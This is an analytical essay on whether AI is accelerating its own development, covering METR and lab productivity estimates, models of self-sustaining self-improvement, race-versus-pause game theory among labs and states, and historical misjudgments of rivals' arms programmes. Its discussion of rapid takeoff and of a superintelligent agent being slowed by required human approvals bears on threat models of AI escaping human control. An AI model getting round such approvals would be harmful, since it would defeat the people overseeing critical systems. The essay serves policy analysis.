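The reported doubling of pace probably reflects a real speedup, but its size is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Infobae adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

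METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to AI assistance, although they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. They saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but they have little confidence in that conclusion. Their view of possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

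Part of the acceleration appears only in models the public cannot use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate of the acceleration in the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, and METR's main figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A rival that judged its lag from public releases would therefore underestimate how far behind it was.

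Staff estimates are much higher than METR's. Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them casually and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier staff survey on similar grounds in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic said that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

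OpenAI's figures show that much of the research still needs people. According to *Research acceleration*, agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them.

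TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. Similar caution applies to Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Both companies are measuring their own work, and leading a piece of work under human supervision is different from replacing the people who set its direction.

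Outside tests also suggest faster progress, though not necessarily a takeoff. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model could cause a single burst of progress without starting a cycle in which each generation speeds up the next.

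Forecasters have been revising their views quickly. thezvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also calculates that the current pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's rapid-takeoff scenario, and that a naive extrapolation reaches full self-improvement in less than a year. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The AI Futures Project last updated its forecasts in August 2026, so they predate METR's findings. The forecasts of 9 to 18 months that Gan used are for how long a takeoff will last once it begins, not whether it has begun.

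### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace would matter less to a leader if it soon levelled off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out under what conditions the pace would keep rising. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. But each discovery also tends to make the next one harder to find.

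They measure the strength of a feedback by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, with no extra people or computing power, progress accelerates by itself. Otherwise it needs ever more people and computing power. They call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion.

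One paper uses Epoch's capabilities index to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining itself. It calculates that this would happen if one extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but seems to be strengthening.

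These estimates put the feedback at roughly 0.6 of the strength needed for a takeoff. If it stayed there and outside inputs, such as computing power, kept growing steadily, a standard growth calculation implies that algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5). So METR's doubled pace does not show that AI has crossed the threshold. But the multiple rises steeply near the threshold, to 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A modest error in the 9 percent figure could therefore make the difference between a manageable speed-up and a takeoff, and that figure relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

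Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could end. AI might improve only some parts of model training, until the other parts limited overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which makes temporary growth spurts likely.

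A spurt would open a large gap between the leader and its rival, then most of that gap would close. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for a while and then slows to doubling every four months. If a rival is three months behind on the same path, the leader is 8 times as capable when its spurt ends. Three months later, when the rival's own spurt ends, the leader is only 1.7 times as capable. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to do something the rival could not undo.

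### Why a gap might not last

Followers also catch up by reading a leader's published work, training on its outputs or stealing its secrets. Public leads are still short. Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Copying would probably help followers less in a fast takeoff, because they can train only on outputs they can get, and a leader might not release its best models. If capability doubled every month, a leader that released a model after three months would by then have one 8 times as capable. Anthropic evidently thinks that secrecy protects it, since it told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Theft would help followers more in a fast takeoff, because a rival that stole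 the newest model would close the whole gap at once. A leader therefore gains more from good security when the takeoff is faster.

The need for experiments may be a more durable limit. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence can help someone choose which idea to test but cannot make the test itself run faster. In Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, each simulated agent has an intelligence β between 0 and 1. This is the chance that it picks the most productive available idea, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is productive, the chance of a productive pick is

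β + (1 − β) × r.

A more intelligent agent's advantage over a less intelligent one therefore cannot exceed the ratio of their β values. Luuk compares an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9, so the limit is 9. He ran simulations in several settings and measured how long each agent took to make every available discovery.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
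|---|---|---|---|
| Much already known, no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Much already known, many dead ends | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Little known, quick digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Little known, slow physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

Luuk calls the result a fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence can do little to speed up work on an easy problem. On a hard one it avoids much wasted effort, but the necessary tests still take time. In the first two rows, the superintelligent agent's relative advantage grows only because the ordinary agent wastes more time. With slow physical tests, even the superintelligent agent needs more than 90 times as long as it does with digital ones.

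The limit of 9 comes from the chosen β values and is weak evidence about real AI. With an ordinary β of 0.009 the limit would be 100, and the simulated speed-up with physical tests was 55. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. The agents also test one idea at a time, whereas an AI company could run many experiments at once. Luuk replies that parallel work cannot shorten a chain of tests in which each depends on the last. But he acknowledges that a better instrument could speed up all later tests, which his simulation leaves out.

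He also accepts that the dilemma is much weaker for digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. But its experiments still take considerable time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Developers short of computing power would therefore have to wait for results, however clever their AI was, which could slow a takeoff without stopping it.

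Luuk's conclusion is also less reassuring for a leader because of how he defines "fast". He means a takeoff lasting minutes to a couple of weeks, and counts months to years as slow. A nine-month takeoff would be slow by that standard, but it could still be too fast for a leader with a three-month margin to recover from a mistake.

The argument is more useful for judging what happens after a rival takes the lead. The rival would still have to turn better AI into weapons, factories or new materials, which requires physical tests and construction. An overtaken country might have months or years to respond, even if it had lost the race in software. This supports doubts that a lead in AI quickly becomes military dominance, though a rival could use cyber capabilities much sooner. In the simulations, raising β from 0.9 to 1 made an agent at most 12 percent faster, which suggests that when both AIs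 are very capable, a rival with the slightly weaker one would not necessarily fall far behind in discoveries. However, Luuk did not model a race, and his agents do not use their discoveries to become more intelligent.

A country can also make being overtaken less harmful by protecting its own critical systems. Luuk simulated mandatory approvals, such as requiring several people to authorise an important action. In the digital setting, these raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to about 52 units and the ordinary agent's from 90 to 146, cutting the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Such approvals on power grids, banks and weapons would slow a rival's attack even if its AI were far better, provided it could not find a way around them. In the example where the pause lowers the risk to 8 percent, defences good enough to raise the value of second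 place from 10 back to 40 would raise the break-even probability from 14 to 20 percent, so the leader could pause while less sure of its margin.

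## When every competitor assumes it may be behind

The analysis so far has assumed a rival that never pauses. A real rival also has to choose between speed and safety, and may be just as unsure of its position. If each expects the other to race, both may race even though both would rather slow down.

### Two level labs

Suppose two labs are exactly level and each decides once whether to pause for 3 months. If only one pauses, the other wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. As in the running example, the winner has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it did not pause and a 14 percent risk if it did. If first place is worth 100 points and second place 40, the average is 70, so each lab expects 0.80 × 70 = 56 points if both race and 0.86 × 70 = 60.2 if both pause.

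| What the labs do | Second place worth 40 | Second place worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 56 each | 76 each |
| Both pause | 60.2 each | 81.7 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, 32 for the other | 80 for the racer, 72 for the other |

When second place is worth 40 points, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Against a rival that pauses it gets 80 instead of 60.2, and against a rival that races it gets 56 instead of 32. So both race, and each ends up 4.2 points worse off than if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's three labs are in a similar position when each turns down delays that would benefit them as a group.

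With second place valued at 90, a lab whose rival pauses gets 81.7 points by pausing too and 80 by racing. A lab whose rival races gets 76 by racing and 72 by pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Both labs do best when both pause, but with these payoffs a lab should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 percent likely to pause.

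The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust problem once second place is worth about 86, but few companies would value it that highly. By the earlier method, even a company with only a 20 percent chance of a lasting loss would value second place at 66. A mainly self-interested lab is therefore probably in a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting its rival would not be enough to make it pause.

### Whether a state gains by racing alone

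Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing to build superintelligence are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by racing while the other holds back. They start from the assumptions that people use to justify the race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

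On those assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. The project would also endanger its builder, which might lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower's army. Even if the builder kept control, the few people running the system would have more power at home than a democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer mutual restraint to a race and will race only if they believe others will.

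The running example shows how large these dangers would have to be. With second place worth 40, a lone racer gets 80 and joint pausing gives 60.2. If racing alone carried a one-in-four chance of a war that left both sides with nothing, the 80 would fall to 60, and joint pausing would become stable. Mutual racing would be stable too, so each state would still have to trust the other to pause.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker when the size of the lead is uncertain. They accept that a state could race without much risk of war if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. A rival that believes it is close behind has less reason to attack and more reason to speed up. The threat of attack therefore restrains a leader most when its lead is wide and its rival knows it.

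The argument is also only as strong as its assumption about military power, for which it offers no support. If AI improves gradually, a rival can keep up and has little reason to start a war, so racing alone remains attractive. Coming second would also be less harmful, which favors a joint pause.

They expect states to be able to check that nobody is running a superintelligence project, because it would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. That is hard to reconcile with how American companies work, since they sell models built with the same methods and computing power they are using to pursue far more capable ones.

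### When both labs think they are behind

Labs are rarely exactly level, and a small known gap makes a joint pause harder. Suppose one lab is a month ahead, both know it, and second place is worth 90. If both pause for 3 months, the leader still comes first and gets 86, while the second lab gets 0.86 × 90 = 77.4. If the second lab instead keeps racing, it overtakes the leader during the pause and gets 80. It would therefore break the agreement, and a leader that expected this would never pause.

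The agreement can hold if neither lab knows which of them is ahead. A lab that thinks it is equally likely to be a month ahead or a month behind expects 81.7 from the joint pause, the average of 86 and 77.4, and still only 80 from breaking the agreement. It keeps the agreement as long as it thinks its chance of being behind is below about 70 percent.

Precaution can prevent an agreement to pause that uncertainty alone would have allowed. If both labs assume they are behind, even though at least one of them must be wrong, each thinks a joint pause would lock it into second place, and both race.

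If second place is worth 40, a lab will keep the agreement only if it thinks its chance of being behind is below 12 percent. The pause would hold only if both labs were almost sure they were leading, which would require overconfidence.

A lab that is a month behind also gains less from speed than it may think. If the leader races too, the lab comes second whatever it does, so in this example speed helps it only if the leader slows down.

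### A leader that pauses and a laggard that does not

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model what can happen when the two sides are unequal. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

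The leader has a capability gap of Δ, and σ measures the uncertainty about the technology. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. At that value, if two states were evenly matched and only one raced, it would have an 82 percent chance of winning.

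Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state facing a rival that pauses should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

A leader has a small q, so it is willing to pause at a lower C than the laggard. Comparing the conditions for both states gives four situations. The table shows the values of C that produce each one when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

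| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Subversion is the worst for a responsible leader. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning prefers to proceed safely because it is likely to win anyway. But its pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent, which tempts the laggard to race. The chance of a catastrophe is still only about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced, because the leader usually wins.

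Agreement can also be harder when one state has a moderate lead than when neither leads. Evenly matched states can agree to pause when C is 1.6, but if one has a 75 percent chance of winning, C must reach 2.9. The state that is behind would give up its best hope of overtaking if it paused, much like the lab that is a month behind.

The 15 percent risk from racing is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though median estimates of extinction itself were often around 5 percent. These estimates are about AI in general, not about what happens when a state races. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk, but in the running example a 3-month pause only lowers the risk from 20 to 14 percent.

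The same 15 percent also determines how much faster a racing state moves, so changing it has two effects.

| Risk from racing | C at which two level states can agree to pause | C at which one would pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In this model, greater danger makes it easier for competitors to pause together but harder for one to pause alone, because a rival that takes more risk also gains more speed.

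Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, and cite polls, open letters and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it cannot show whether any government considers a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good, or nine times as bad.

In their model, each state also knows the gap exactly. They expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a joint pause stable in more cases. The example of the two labs a month apart supports this when each lab thinks it may well be ahead, but not when both assume they are behind.

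### Stopping when the rival stops

If a lab could see its rival stop and could respond, it would not have to bet everything on one decision. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, each advancing at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end all profits, and that risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

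A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the current hazard. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm can stop there without fear of being left behind because it knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

That point can still come very late, even when firms watch each other perfectly. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that is one unit of development ahead takes 73 percent of the market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit and keeps growing. By their formulas, the firms stop in equilibrium after between about 1.9 and 3.5 units, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is between 44 and 78 percent.

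If news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes stable for both firms, which makes a disaster certain. The length of delay needed depends on how patient the firms are. In an example where racing firms face a disaster after one unit of time on average, the average delay can reach 15 units before an endless race becomes stable. If the firms discounted future profits five times as heavily, the limit would be 3 units.

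Low trust between firms does more damage than delayed news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With an average delay of 2 units, their formulas give the following results.

| Chance that the rival would ever stop | Patient firms | Firms that discount five times as heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Every equilibrium is an endless race | below 9% | below 26% |
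| Both an endless race and an immediate stop are stable | 9% to 17% | 26% to 72% |
| An endless race becomes less likely as trust grows | above 17% | above 72% |

In the middle column, firms need so little trust because a disaster is close and a successful stop preserves their profits indefinitely. Real labs probably need more trust, since their investors are impatient and the danger is less obvious.

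A precautionary racer would look exactly like the crazy type to its rival. A lab that continues because its lead might be thin has a reason for each decision, but if it applies that reason however large its lead is, it never stops. A careful rival would then be right not to stop first. Two labs that reason this way would have good grounds to distrust each other, even though neither is reckless.

Faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If the patient firms think their rival has about an 8 percent chance of ever stopping, they can both stop at once when the average delay in news is above 2.3 units. If the delay is cut to 1 unit, they can no longer do so. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

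All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the systems firms have already built remain dangerous, a high but constant hazard cannot halt the race. A firm in constant danger has less future profit to protect, so a little extra risk matters less to it. This case fits a world in which rivals keep very capable models in use during a pause.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

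In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full speed. There is no danger until the most capable system goes beyond what safety research can handle.

The cooperative rule is the earlier race-then-pause strategy, in which the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Meanwhile, the follower runs at full speed. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its lead in return for a future in which neither firm takes the risk of outpacing safety.

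Whether this is stable depends on how much a firm gains by advancing. Let α be the rate at which its own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the effective hazard, an average measure of the danger from racing. Racing is the only one of the two strategies that is stable when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β),

and only the cooperative rule is stable when

λ > (1 − g)α.

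Between these limits, both are stable. The range is wide when β is close to α, meaning that most of what a firm gains is lost by its rival. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which helps cooperation.

In the middle range, a firm's choice again depends on what it expects of its rival. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.345 per unit of initial profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Slowing down lowers its profit by less than 2 percent, but a profit-maximising firm would still refuse. If the rival followed the cooperative rule, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

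The leader also has to start waiting early enough. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth, and the leader keeps racing even under the cooperative rule.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh measure hidden progress by the lag between finishing a model and deploying it, when the rival cannot see it, and give a formula for the longest lag at which a pace agreement holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 59 percent, that safety moves at half of full speed, and that firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. The hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

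| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 7% | 5 months |
| 10% | just under a year |
| 20% | 2.6 years |
| 50% or more | any lag |

A lag as long as the six months OpenAI spent working on GPT-4 before its release would be too long at a hazard of 7 percent, but not at 10 percent. Two labs that disagree slightly about the danger could therefore disagree about whether an agreement is safe to join. The model also includes only risk from deployed systems. If an unreleased system can do harm, secret progress weakens the agreement and also endangers the rival that kept its word.

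### Hostility and the size of the gap

In most of the models so far, a close race is the hardest to restrain. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader.

In one model, two states repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up in each round. At the top level, a state can deploy safely. Below that, it risks a disaster that harms both states, and the risk is greatest if it deploys the most powerful version it can build. A state at the middle level can choose a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the two states.

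A laggard waits until it catches up unless it is hostile and its technology might already work. In that case it deploys at once, because it expects to lose if it waits. Catching up makes such a laggard less dangerous, because it can then deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better.

This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, but the danger differs between the two models. In their model, as in the running example, the danger comes from developing the technology quickly, and sprinting helps most when the two sides are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger comes from using a technology before understanding it, and a state that catches up understands more. The first seems closer to companies training ever stronger models, and the second to a government deciding whether to trust a new AI system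 in its weapons.

Higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model, but better safety research sometimes increases it. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits but the leader still deploys, and above 20 percent both wait. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy, making the race more dangerous.

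If a leader publishes its safety methods during a pause, they protect everyone when a rival would have gone ahead anyway, as a hostile rival probably would. Publishing them can backfire if only fear of an accident was holding the rival back.

The analysis looks only at the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, so states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

### What holds when nobody knows the margin

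None of these models has a leader that starts out unsure of its lead. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can become unsure during the race, because news of a rival may reach them late.

| Model | What each side knows | Can it respond to the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | The exact gap | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | That the two started level, but not always whether the rival has stopped | Yes |
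| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both capabilities, at once or after a fixed lag | Yes |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Both levels of knowledge in every round | Yes |

Uncertainty about the margin plays a larger role in the static race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but competitors in those models cannot respond to each other.

Several rules for the leader depend on knowing how far ahead it is. A leader that plans to pause until its rival catches up must be able to tell when that happens. The leader in the Subversion case pauses because it knows it has a 90 percent chance of winning, and a leader that thought its chance was 50 percent would have to fear catastrophe far more to do the same. The finding that a close race can be safer than an uneven one is also of little use to a lab that does not know which kind it is in.

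A lab unsure of its lead can still use its beliefs to decide whether to pause. Suppose it thinks its rival may be level, four months ahead or four months behind, with the last two equally likely. If the gap is four months, a 3-month pause cannot change who wins, so the lab gains 6 points by pausing if it is ahead and nothing if it is behind. If the labs are level and the rival races, the lab loses 24 points by pausing when second place is worth 40, and 4 points when second place is worth 90. Pausing against a racing rival is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the labs are level is below 11 percent when second place is worth 40, or below 43 percent when it is worth 90.

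The United States might meet the 43 percent condition in a contest with China, and perhaps the stricter one if it trusts the measured gaps. Two leading American companies would struggle to meet even the 43 percent condition, because they are so often level.

In the two-lab game and in both models of states, competitors find it easier to hold back when losing matters less to them. The opposite can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's models of firms. There, the more each firm's progress cuts the other's profits, the less attractive an endless race becomes compared with slowing down or stopping together.

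Labs still have reason to pause together when nobody knows the size of the lead. In the running example, a joint 3-month pause raises the leading lab's payoff from 80 to 86 and the other lab's from 32 to 34.4 or from 72 to 77.4. Each lab can therefore see that it gains without knowing whether it is ahead.

To keep such an agreement, each lab needs proof that the other has stopped, which it can get without measuring the gap between them. An inspector could confirm that no large training run was under way without revealing how good either lab's models were. If the labs cared little about who won, keeping the ranking private might help, because a lab that learned it was a month behind would have a reason to cheat.

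## Past races in which governments misjudged a rival

Governments have often had to guess at a secretive rival's progress, usually without inspectors. In three cases, later records show what the rival was doing. During the Second World War, the Allies feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany was nowhere near building one. In the late 1950s, American officials thought the Soviet Union was racing ahead in long-range missiles when it had deployed hardly any. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and within about two years the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme in secret.

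*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), by the policy researchers Belfield and Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses the German bomb and the missiles and argues that fears of a rival's lead can be overblown and harmful. The biological weapons case is the obvious counterexample.

### The German atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, people on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American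 ones were due.

Compton had no intelligence about German work, so he assumed that German scientists knew whatever the Americans knew. Some people now recommend the same assumption to an AI leader that cannot observe its rival's progress. Compton's guess was reasonable. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, in December 1938, and Germany had an official uranium research programme by the spring of 1939. Its army later captured uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy water plant in Norway. Some reactors need heavy water. In 1940 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York.

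Germany then fell far behind. In January 1941 a miscalculation led its researchers to reject graphite as a reactor material, which left them dependent on heavy water. Szilard had recently persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not discover the mistake by reading journals. In June 1942, as Belfield and Ruhl recount, Hitler decided against a crash programme because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, at a time when the Americans were overestimating the German programme.

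When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its researchers had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had built one in December 1942, so the American lead on that step was at least 29 months.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely, but could not treat the matter as settled while definite possibilities remained. This reasoning is close to maximin, since an unlikely worst case decides the choice. But even without that rule, a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could justify hurrying if the monopoly would be bad enough.

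Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German atomic work. In November 1944 it found documents at the University of Strasbourg showing that Germany had not got beyond research and development. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called this evidence "irrefutable" and pointed out that it came eight months before the first American test. The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of the German uranium.

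The American government kept going. It tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, although Japan was not a competitor either. A group of Japanese experts had concluded in early 1943 that their country might need ten years or more to build a bomb. The American project's purpose had shifted from deterring Germany to defeating Japan. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words.

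Joseph Rotblat, a Pole on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. He had doubts well before he left, but stayed because he couldn't rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, according to remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave at that point.

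Others had joined for the same reason, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. Most often, they told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

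A precautionary racer is supposed to slow down once it is convinced that its lead is wide. The American government became convinced and did not slow down, so the Alsos findings about Germany's bomb program had little effect on that decision. The war with Japan gave it another reason to continue, so the case doesn't prove that the project ran on momentum alone. It does show how easily a project can acquire a new purpose by the time the original one disappears, when the money, factories and staff are already in place.

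### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. It launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared such figures with American plans and began to speak of a "missile gap".

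US intelligence agencies had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none of missiles in the field. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, describes how analysts made their estimates despite this. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests by that summer but counted only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but still thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

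By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected missile launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow, who led much of the CIA's work on the problem, calculated that a force as large as the forecasts implied would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. But U-2 spy planes had left much of the country unphotographed, and the estimators decided that the lack of evidence did not rule out deployment.

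They also felt obliged to give a number. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give none on such thin evidence, but that the missile was too great a threat to leave out. The table compares the forecast the agencies approved in February 1960 with the launcher count that analysts later established.

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
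|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast by the agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

In the estimate of August 1960, the American armed services disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The Air Force, which flew the bombers and was building the American ICBMs, predicted 700. The Army and Navy predicted 200, and the CIA's director settled on 400. Parkinson and Potter write that the dissents served the short-term interests of the individual services. Even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true figure.

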